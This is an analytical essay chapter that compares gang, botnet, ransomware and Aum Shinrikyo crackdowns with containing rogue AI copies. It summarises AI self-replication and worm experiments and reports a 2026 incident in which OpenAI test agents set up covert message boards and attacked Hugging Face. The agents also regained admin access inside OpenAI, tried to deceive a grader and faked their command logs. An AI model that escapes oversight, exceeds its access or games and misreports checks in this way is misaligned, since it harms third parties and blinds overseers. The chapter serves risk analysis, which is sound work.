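Even a fairly accurate search leads to many wrongful arrests when its targets are rare. Gang members were about 1 per cent of El Salvador's population. If police mistook only one in every 100 non-members for a gang member, and arrested everyone they suspected, they would lock up about 62,000 innocent people. By Socorro Jurídico's estimate, they wrongly arrested about one in every 200 non-members, though the risk was far higher for young men in poor neighbourhoods. A stricter standard of evidence would have spared many of these people but left more gang members free. The government chose to catch as many gang members as possible. Its campaign shows that a state can suppress a group without reliably telling members from bystanders, as long as it accepts many wrongful arrests and nobody can make it stop.

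The mass arrests have not yet eradicated the gangs. Most of their members are alive in prison, where both gangs have reorganised before, and the government still says it needs its emergency powers. Nobody has tested whether the gangs would return if those powers lapsed.

A government hunting a rogue AI population might face a similar choice. Suppose investigators could not tell which computers were running its copies, but knew that nearly all of the copies needed a certain kind of chip. The government could switch off every machine with such chips, or every rented server whose customer had not proved their identity, and let the owners or customers apply to have them switched back on. Businesses and hospitals that relied on those machines would be in a similar position to the people wrongly arrested. The government would have to consider how long these organizations could manage without the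 machines and how many copies were running on other hardware. Unlike a gang member still at large, who cannot rebuild MS-13 alone, a single surviving copy might be able to rebuild the population. Many of the computers would also be in other countries, whereas Bukele needed only his own police and soldiers.

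## Botnets and ransomware gangs that return after takedowns

To fight botnets, police and software companies already hunt for hostile programs on other people's computers in many countries at once. A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers controlled by one operator, usually without their owners noticing. The operator can use them to steal passwords or send spam, or sell access to other criminals. Some of the buyers are ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Most of these gangs now also steal the files and threaten to publish them.

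### How a takedown works

A takedown cuts a criminal group off from the computers it depends on. The malicious software (malware) on an infected machine has to connect to its controller's servers, so it contains their addresses or a way to work them out. Investigators study the malware to find these addresses, then get court orders to seize the servers and web domains. They often point the domains at a server of their own, called a sinkhole, which sends no commands but records every infected machine that connects to it.

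If investigators can identify the people in charge, the police try to arrest them. Cleaning the infected machines is a separate job, done mostly by antivirus programs and software updates. Internet providers also sometimes contact customers whose machines appear in the sinkhole's records.

A group can therefore lose its servers but keep its code, people, infected machines or customers.

| Target | Takedown | What survived | Recovery |
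|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Early 2009 | Millions of infected machines | None; its controllers gave up |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Code, leaders and criminal partners | 10 months |
| LockBit | February 2024 | Code, leader and some customers | New website in days, relaunch after 19 months |
| Lumma Stealer | May 2025 | Code, developer and customers | Weeks |

### Conficker's abandoned machines

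Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed, but by January a third of machines still lacked the fix. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web domains every day. The controllers could send orders by registering just one of them, while defenders had to block all 250.

Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain registries and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to block the domains that the Conficker botnet's controllers could use to update it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how two small mistakes in March 2009 let the controllers reach part of the botnet and update it. The new version generated a list of 50,000 possible domains a day, which gave defenders far more to block, and could also pass updates directly between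 infected machines. In April the controllers used it to spread a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people bought. They later abandoned the botnet, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business.

Many machines stayed infected with Conficker after its controllers lost interest in them. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number at well over six million in spring 2010. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that at least four million internet addresses were still calling in during 2011. These counts are probably too high, because one machine can appear under several addresses. After correcting for this, Asghari and colleagues still found nearly a million infected machines in 2014.

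Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national programmes to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these programmes had no visible effect on Conficker. Owners seemed to be removing the worm even more slowly than they were replacing machines that ran Windows XP, which was obsolete by then. The comparison may be a little unfair. Germany's programme opened in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker, and some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without a controller didn't justify contacting customers.

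Conficker is a good example of containment without eradication. The Conficker Working Group failed to clean up the infected machines, but it kept almost everyone from using them, with little disruption to their owners. This worked because the machines depended on instructions from outside. But a rogue AI copy that carried its own model could keep working after defenders cut it off from every other copy.

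### Emotet's return

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins and grew into a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Paganini (2021), in *Operation Reacharound*, puts the number of servers at 700 or more. Police also arrested two people who had helped run the servers. German police then led a clean-up that removed Emotet from the infected machines on 25 April, NetSec.news reports. They used Emotet's own update system, so owners did not have to clean their computers themselves.

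The Emotet takedown was about as thorough as takedowns get, but the leaders were still free. Brad Haas, an analyst at the email security company Cofense, predicted soon afterward that Emotet would probably be back within the year. He reasoned that even if its leaders retired, someone else would take over the remains of the operation and its relationships with other gangs, because there was so much money to be made.

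Emotet returned in mid-November, ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes new control servers appearing after months with none. Emotet had lost its infected machines, so another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, partly because it had a backup way of reaching its machines. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emotet Returns* found that the new version communicated much as the old one had, apart from added encryption. It also sent fake replies to real email conversations, apparently stolen from earlier victims. The gang had therefore kept its code, at least some of its stolen data, and its ties to TrickBot's operators.

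Emotet went quiet in spring 2023 without another takedown. Microsoft had by then begun blocking the kind of Office attachment that Emotet relied on, which may have hurt it more than losing 700 servers in the earlier takedown. Fixing a weakness that a group exploits also hinders every later version of the group, at least until it finds another.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, seems to have learned from cases like this. Since May 2024, it has used Operation Endgame to attack several botnets and malware services at once, so that fewer are left to help the others rebuild. TrickBot was among the first targets.

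### LockBit after February 2024

LockBit rented out ransomware. Its developer supplied the software and website, and "affiliates" broke into companies and gave the group 20 per cent of any ransom. The security company Trend Micro attributes between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *How LockBit’s legacy is changing the ransomware market* cites US Treasury totals of more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and at least $500 million in ransoms.

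In February 2024 police from Britain, the United States and other countries took over LockBit's website, shut down 34 servers in eight countries and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, according to the technology news site The Stack. They also tried to destroy the group's reputation by using the website to publish what they had learned about it, including that it did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim had paid. In May they named its administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

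The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reports that soon after the takedown, active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and monthly LockBit attacks in the United Kingdom were down by 73 per cent. Up to 114 of the original affiliates had paid to join and apparently never earned anything, which probably hurt recruitment. LockBit had put up a new website, but it padded the list of victims with old cases and attacks by other gangs.

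Khoroshev was still free. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so ransomware gangs can shelter there much as insurgents shelter in a friendly neighbouring country. Police have more success where the local government cooperates. In November 2026 Ukrainian police and the FBI arrested four alleged members of a gang that had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies (Markovic (2026), in *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million*).

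LockBit dropped out of the ten most active gangs in October 2024. It released a new version of its ransomware that winter, but Arete, a company that helps victims of cyberattacks, saw no attacks that used it in 2025. The group was still extorting people, though. In May 2025, a hacker leaked LockBit's database, which included more than 4,400 messages between the gang and its victims from that winter and spring.

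The group relaunched in September 2025 with LockBit 5.0. Bitdefender (2026), another security company, found that LockBit claimed no victims between June and November that year, while Vali Cyber cites about a dozen in September alone. Both may be right, since gangs usually name only victims who refuse to pay.

Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 163 victims named by LockBit in the first quarter of 2026, making it the fourth most active gang, but cautioned that some might be recycled or invented. Even if all were real, LockBit's share of the victims named by all gangs was less than 8 per cent, down from 20 to 30 per cent before the takedown. The comeback also seems to have faded. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* recorded only 18 new victims in the 30 days to 22 August, a third of the monthly rate in early 2026.

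So the takedown did lasting damage to LockBit but much less to the people who had worked with it, because they could join other gangs or start their own. Check Point Research traces one newcomer, The Gentlemen, to a man who had worked with LockBit and two other gangs before joining a fourth, Qilin. He left Qilin in a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. His new gang named no victims in August 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026, three more than LockBit. It started with access to about 14,700 network security devices that its members had probably broken into before the gang existed. As with Mexico's cartels, experienced people and their tools survived the organisation.

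Fear of the police may have changed whom LockBit attacks. Americans used to make up more than half of its victims, but in early 2026 they made up about a fifth. Check Point Research suspects that the gang is avoiding countries that pursue it hard, although it may instead have recruited affiliates who prefer other targets.

### Lumma Stealer's lost customers

Lumma Stealer was a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency, which its Russian developer rented to other criminals from $250 a month. Microsoft found it on about 394,000 Windows computers in the two months before the takedown. In May 2025 a US court let Microsoft seize or block about 2,300 of its domains, while the US Justice Department seized the web addresses where customers logged in. The operators gave their customers three new addresses the next day, and the Justice Department seized those a day later.

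Nobody arrested the developer, who promised his customers that the service would continue. By June and July, Lumma was attacking nearly as many computers as before.

Other criminals did Lumma more damage than the takedown. In the autumn someone published what they said were the names and personal details of its core members, and many customers left for two competing programs, Vidar and StealC. Lumma's activity fell sharply, then began to pick up in late October. Customers seem to have cared more about whether its operators were safe to deal with than about a few days without service. The police attack on LockBit's reputation also relied on criminals having to trust strangers, but copies of one AI model might not need to trust anyone but each other, unless they hired people or bought stolen access.

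### Attacks and payments

Takedowns have not reduced the total number of ransomware attacks for long. The figures below, all from Check Point, are counts of the victims that gangs named on their websites.

| Quarter | Named victims |
|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 977 |
| January–March 2025 | 2,285 |
| October–December 2025 | 2,416 |
| January–March 2026 | 2,122 |
| July–September 2026 | 2,830 |

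The last figure is a record and comes from *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). Police disrupted the largest gang in the first of these quarters, and a year later the quarterly total had more than doubled. About 390 of the victims in early 2025 came from a single campaign by another gang, but the total would have nearly doubled without them. The number of active gangs grew from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, then fell to 71 as the larger ones absorbed affiliates from those that had closed.

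Ransom payments, by contrast, have fallen since 2023. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $892 million in 2024. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2025 is $820 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, but this will probably rise to about $900 million as the company identifies more payments. The share of victims who paid fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and then to 28 per cent in 2025.

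Since claimed attacks rose by half in 2025, these percentages imply that the number of victims who paid fell by about a third. The total paid hardly changed because the median payment was much larger, at nearly $60,000. These figures are approximate because gangs invent some victims, which makes the share who pay look smaller, and many victims who pay quickly never appear on a gang's website.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in payments the takedowns caused. The police showed that LockBit had broken its promise to delete stolen data, which gives victims less reason to pay for such a promise. The police also obtained more than 2,500 keys for unlocking LockBit victims' files. But the share of victims who pay was already falling before the LockBit operation, and companies have been getting better at restoring their files from backups.

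Governments have not contained the number of ransomware attacks, but they may have contained the gangs' income, at somewhat under $1 billion a year. The disruption costs victims far more than the ransoms do, though both losses are far below catastrophic harm.

### Tests of self-spreading AI

In each of these cases, people did the rebuilding. They wrote new code, set up servers and made deals with other gangs, and this took time. Two experiments in 2026 tested how much an AI model could do by itself to spread.

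Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran the first, in May. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade gave each model a single instruction to break into a named server, copy a working AI system onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered questions.

| Model | What it copied | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
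|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | The larger Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The larger Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The models sometimes refused, and the larger Qwen model did so in 77 of its 124 runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 7 per cent. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it not to refuse, and a rogue AI trying to spread would have no reason to refuse. Success rates rose very quickly, from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for the version released nine months later.

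In the run across three continents, the smaller Qwen model made three copies in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single demonstration doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In a more controlled version with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

Palisade had made the targets easy. Each server had a planted flaw, no defences and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Each also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are both powerful enough and poorly protected. At a success rate of one in three, the number of copies would grow only if each copy made, on average, more than three attempts on such machines before someone shut it down.

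The second experiment, in June, used a whole network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto around an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single data-centre chip. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, into a closed network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. On average, it gained full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or 62 per cent of the network.

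The Toronto worm's individual break-in attempts failed more often than they succeeded, but other copies kept trying the same machines until one got in. An ordinary worm such as Conficker carries a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws it uses stops it. The Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. It could also read public security notices while running, and in 41 of 67 attempts it took control of machines through flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Cleaning one machine might not help for long, because surviving copies could break into it again.

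However, the worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day. WannaCry, an ordinary worm, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. Every machine in the test had at least one planted flaw, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewall or human defender. Guan and colleagues also gave the worm ready-made tools for installing itself, but deliberately left out anything that would help it hide.

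In the main runs, the worm's copies used a model running on a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided, so those runs did not test whether the worm could install its own model. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts.

More recent models can break into much harder targets. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test did not involve copying, and OpenAI does not publish the models' weights. OpenAI's test agents also broke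 into some real networks in July 2026.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a worm like Toronto's would do outside the laboratory, but its design suggests that defenders could target the machines that run its model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have chips that could run it, and copies on the other 28 had to send their questions to one of those five. If defenders found and disconnected all five, the rest would be much like Conficker's abandoned machines, still infected but without instructions. If they missed even one, it could still serve the other copies, though more slowly. Guan and colleagues warn that a later worm could steal access to commercial AI services or rented cloud computers. Defenders would then also need quick help from the companies that provide them, since Palisade's models took only 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy.

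## Aum Shinrikyo, a small group with chemical weapons

Governments usually judge containment by counting what remains, such as fighters or infected machines, which makes sense as long as a small group can do only a little harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best-known exception. A core of about a dozen members carried out two attacks with the nerve agent sarin that killed 22 people and injured more than 6,500. They had also tried several times to spread biological weapons in and around Tokyo, and those attacks could have killed far more people if the weapons had worked.

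### From yoga school to sarin

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1989 the group had about 4,000 members, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 in Japan and many more in Russia. Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent the end of the world, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

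Aum Shinrikyo ran about 20 businesses, including computer shops and restaurants, and some estimates put its assets above $1 billion. Its members included chemists and doctors, and it spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons.

Its violence escalated over several years. When a follower accidentally died during a religious exercise in 1988, Asahara had the body secretly burned. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 the group ran for parliament, spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. That year it sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In 1993 it tried anthrax in Tokyo,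 again without harming anyone. Neighbours of one Aum building complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack two years later.

Sarin worked better. On 27 June 1994 members released it from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill the judges in a legal case against the group. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight other people died, one of them in 2008. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife the gas had left in a coma, but by early 1995 they were planning to raid Aum. On 20 March, two days before the raid was due, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives the toll as 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

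### Why the weapons fell short

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of the weapons programme. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. Starting in 2008, the team interviewed senior Aum members in prison, some of them on death row.

The group's chief biologist had trained as a virologist and had little practical experience with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. One member slipped into a tank of what should have been one of the most poisonous substances known and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. The group sprayed the liquid from its trucks anyway. Perhaps nobody wanted to tell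 Asahara it was harmless, since his lieutenants often exaggerated their progress to please him.

The study found that the police were "remarkably lax", but even their minor interventions did a lot of damage to Aum. In autumn 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders for a fraudulent land purchase. The police didn't know about the weapons, but the group assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed this work in 1992.

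Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, thinks the biological programme had so many faults that correcting any one of them would not have made it work, but that a more competent group might avoid many of them. Aum kept trying after repeated failures because they had done it little harm. Fox News quotes the study's rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. If this is roughly right, police can protect the public without destroying a group, provided they interrupt its work often enough.

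### The successor groups

While Asahara was in hiding, other members left a device in Shinjuku station that was meant to release poison gas, but staff put it out in time. The police found him in May 1995, and a parcel bomb that month badly injured an aide to Tokyo's governor. Prosecutors eventually charged almost 200 members, and Japan hanged Asahara and 12 of his followers in July 2018.

The government never banned the religion itself. In 1997 an independent commission rejected a request to dissolve the group, because Aum no longer seemed an immediate danger. Parliament then passed a law that lets officials watch any organisation that has committed indiscriminate mass murder. Since January 2000, Aum's successors have had to admit inspectors to their buildings and report their members, property and money every three months.

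| | March 1995 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members in Japan | 11,400 | About 1,600 |
| Sites | 35 | 30 |

These figures come from *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, a yearly security review from Japan's Ministry of Justice. About 250 of the 1,600 members live in the groups' buildings. A separate ministry summary, *オウム真理教の危険性*, puts the groups' reported assets at 67 million yen, or less than half a million dollars. The groups also have newer members. More than 860 people joined in the ten years to 2023, according to Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members*.

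There are three main successor groups. Aleph, the best known, and a smaller group that left it in 2015 still openly revere Asahara. The third, Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), says it has broken with him, but the government disputes this. The Public Security Intelligence Agency carried out 106 inspections between January 2024 and October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026), a Japanese news report. On 2 November 2026 the agency asked to renew the surveillance for the ninth time. The current term ends on 31 January 2027.

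Aleph has resisted the surveillance. 公安審査委員会's *決定の概要* (2026), a decision from September 2026, found that it had failed to report some members, three sites, eight businesses and at least ten bank accounts. The commission that supervises the surveillance therefore barred it from using all or part of 15 sites and from accepting gifts for six months, the eighth such order since 2023. These orders seem to have an effect, since the Ministry of Justice attributes the latest fall in membership, from about 1,650, mainly to the closure of Aleph's training halls. Aleph has responded by teaching online, sometimes from vehicles.

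The government also says Asahara's second son secretly runs Aleph. He denies this and is suing over an attempted inspection of his home. Jiji Press's *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026) quotes him as saying he has never been a member.

None of the three groups has carried out a mass attack, so Japan has contained Aum's remnant for three decades, with far gentler methods than El Salvador used to suppress its gangs. It is unclear how much the surveillance contributed. The Public Security Intelligence Agency says the groups' dangerous nature has not changed, but it has an interest in saying so, because watching them is a large part of its work. Most members may never have wanted to hurt anyone. Even in the 1990s, many who worked in the weapons facilities probably didn't know what they were making.

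The remnant is harmless because it no longer has the leader who ordered the killings, the chemists, the facilities or most of the money, and it could not easily replace any of these without the inspectors noticing. Its small size can't be the reason, since it has more than 100 times as many members today as there were people who carried out the attacks.

### Why few groups attempt mass killing

After the subway attack and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, several prominent American officials and scholars wrongly predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Very few armed groups have even tried to kill thousands of people at once, probably mainly because of a lack of skill, dependence on other people, fear of retaliation and members' scruples. Each of these might restrain a rogue AI less than it restrains people, though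 in some cases it might restrain the AI more.

Lack of skill stopped Aum's biological programme. It also limited the Islamic State, which used chlorine and mustard gas dozens of times but killed far more people with guns and ordinary bombs. A capable AI would know more biology and chemistry than Aum's scientists did, and so would every copy of it. However, Aum's biologists failed at the practical work, and an AI would need people or machines to do that work for it. It could deceive those people about the purpose of the work, as Aum seems to have done with many of its own members, though suppliers and laboratories might become suspicious.

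AI companies and governments take the possible loss of this barrier seriously. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries and backed by about 30 governments, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. The best direct experiment, "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (2026), found no overall benefit from AI help. It gave a series of biology tasks to 153 people with little laboratory experience, and 5.2 per cent of those with AI help finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. But the models tested are now well over a year old, and the experiment covered beginners who asked an AI for advice, not skilled staff directed by an AI.

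Dependence on other people restrains criminals most. Ransomware gangs need victims who can pay, cartels need customers, and El Salvador's gangs lived on money extorted from local shops and bus companies. Many insurgents need villagers to feed and hide them. Aum also depended on its members and businesses, but Asahara expected the society around him to end soon, so he had little reason to preserve it.

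A rogue AI would depend on society more heavily than any of these groups. Until machines could supply its chips and electricity without people, an AI that destroyed civilisation would destroy itself too. This is a good argument against an early attempt at human extinction, at least by an AI that aims to keep running and understands this dependence. It is a much weaker argument against catastrophic harm, defined here as millions of deaths or more. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, and data centres kept running throughout. An AI could therefore kill millions of people without cutting off its own electricity.

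Fear of retaliation seems to deter groups that have something to lose. Aum dismantled its weapons facilities when threatened with a police raid in 1990, but when threatened with another in 1995 it attacked the subway, apparently to disrupt the raid. By then it may have believed that the police would destroy it whatever it did.

A rogue AI might be harder to deter, since it might not mind losing individual copies. But almost any long-term goal is easier to pursue while some copies survive, so an AI might still avoid provoking governments into switching off most of the world's chips. Governments might put much less effort into hunting a population of copies that lived by petty fraud than one that had killed thousands. The AI loses this incentive for restraint if governments intend to delete every copy anyway, as they probably would. Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. Aum remained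 free for nine months after its attack in Matsumoto because the police suspected someone else, and a disease outbreak might be even harder to trace.

Members' scruples matter partly because large plots need many people, any of whom may refuse, leave or inform the police. Aum reduced this risk by keeping its attacks within a small circle. Each crime also made the next one easier, and the earlier murders made it harder to leave because everyone involved was already guilty of a serious crime.

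AI developers train their models to refuse to help with mass killing, and some of that training might survive an escape. An AI that disobeys its operators to keep running may still be unwilling to kill anyone. In Palisade's copying tests, one model usually refused even to break into a server. But further training can remove such refusals. Copies of one model would also tend to agree, so they may all object or all go along. Adding more copies therefore gives much less protection than adding more human conspirators, since in a group of a hundred people there is a fair chance that at least one will object.

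These considerations make an early attempt to cause human extinction look unlikely, but they are much less reassuring about an attack that kills millions. A lack of skill is probably the most important restraint at present, and AI developers are trying to make their models more skilled.

### Size and capacity for harm

Reducing a group to a few members limits the harm it can do only as long as great harm requires many people. If each member of a 12-person group kills two people a year with a gun, the group kills 24. If the police arrest nine members, the remaining three will kill six people a year, so the arrests cut the harm by three-quarters.

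The second group has a weapon that would kill 10,000 people and needs three members to use it. Arresting nine members leaves the group just as dangerous. Only the tenth arrest helps, because two people can't use the weapon. More generally, a group of n members who each do harm h causes total harm of hn, which falls with every arrest. If the group needs m members for an attack that does harm K, it can do K whenever n is at least m. Containing it then means keeping it below m members, which is almost the same as eradicating it if m is one or two.

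A group's size matters most while it is still trying to obtain a weapon, and much less once it has one. Aum needed money, buildings and unwitting helpers before its core members could attack, so a much smaller organisation would probably have taken longer or given up.

The anthrax letters suggest that a biological attack may need very few people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, sent them alone. He killed himself before trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one man with the right training and a government laboratory carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had failed to do with thousands of members and millions of dollars.

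Japan could disarm Aum by imprisoning the few people who knew how to make sarin. This would not work against copies of one AI model, because any surviving copy would have the same knowledge as the deleted ones. Governments would have to rely more on controlling access to laboratories, dangerous materials and weapons, which are not copied along with the model.

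## OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

OpenAI's shutdown of its own test agents in July 2026 is the closest anyone has come to suppressing a population of AI copies. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a hacking test, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

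OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. One of them was Hjalmar Wijk, apparently the author of the 2024 comment on rogue AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it set the dates they covered and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes.

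### The first message board

The agents had no direct access to the internet, so OpenAI gave them a shared service called Artifactory for installing software. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note on the service asking others to upload it. Other agents came across such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

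On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their traffic overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and cancelled the agents' credentials. The next day it had a fresh version running, which erased the old messages as a side effect. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

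### The second message board

By the afternoon of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. Botnet operators also rebuild after a takedown, using people, code and contacts that the police missed. In this case the earlier messages were gone and the tests had started afresh, so the main thing that survived was the model. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind this model. Starting new copies of the model was apparently enough to bring the behaviour back.

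An agent that had concluded its test problem was impossible started the board that most of the agents used, with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the total, including shared files, was over 70,000. The agent that started the board had a limited computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same problem and a much larger budget. The newer agent then gave out jobs to others, organising work that involved hundreds of agents. Agents agreed on rules for who could change shared files, and some began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. But agents also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and lost time on mistaken theories.

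### The attack and the shutdown

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal secret files and then to run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least a few hours joined in. They took four private code repositories and some private test data.

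The attack was fading before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's systems. Some of those active on 19 July ran on a different research model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. An alert that day led staff to begin shutting down the tests, 68 days after the first message. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and took its first containment measures. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created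 and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used this family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Finding them all took ten days from the alert, even though OpenAI owned the computers and could search them freely.

The partial shutdown of 5 July failed because it removed the agents' means of communication but left OpenAI free to start the same model again. The later shutdown worked because OpenAI stopped using the model and moved its weights to restricted storage. OpenAI still has the weights, so the model has not quite been eradicated, but no agent can restart it from them without getting past OpenAI's controls.

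### What the agents were trying to do

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of the board's creation, agents worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automatic grader to check how they had obtained each string. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

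OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal test solutions (OpenAI 2026). Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were trying to pass a test, but found that they more often wanted information about the grader. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, roughly 60 mainly wanted this information, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These numbers are rough because an AI model sorted the agents by motive and the investigators did not check its work in detail.

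Neither investigation found that the agents were trying to survive. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. One went ahead after another agent told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Agents learned to make their records show one command while they ran another, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such false entries. They did this to fool the grader, and rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

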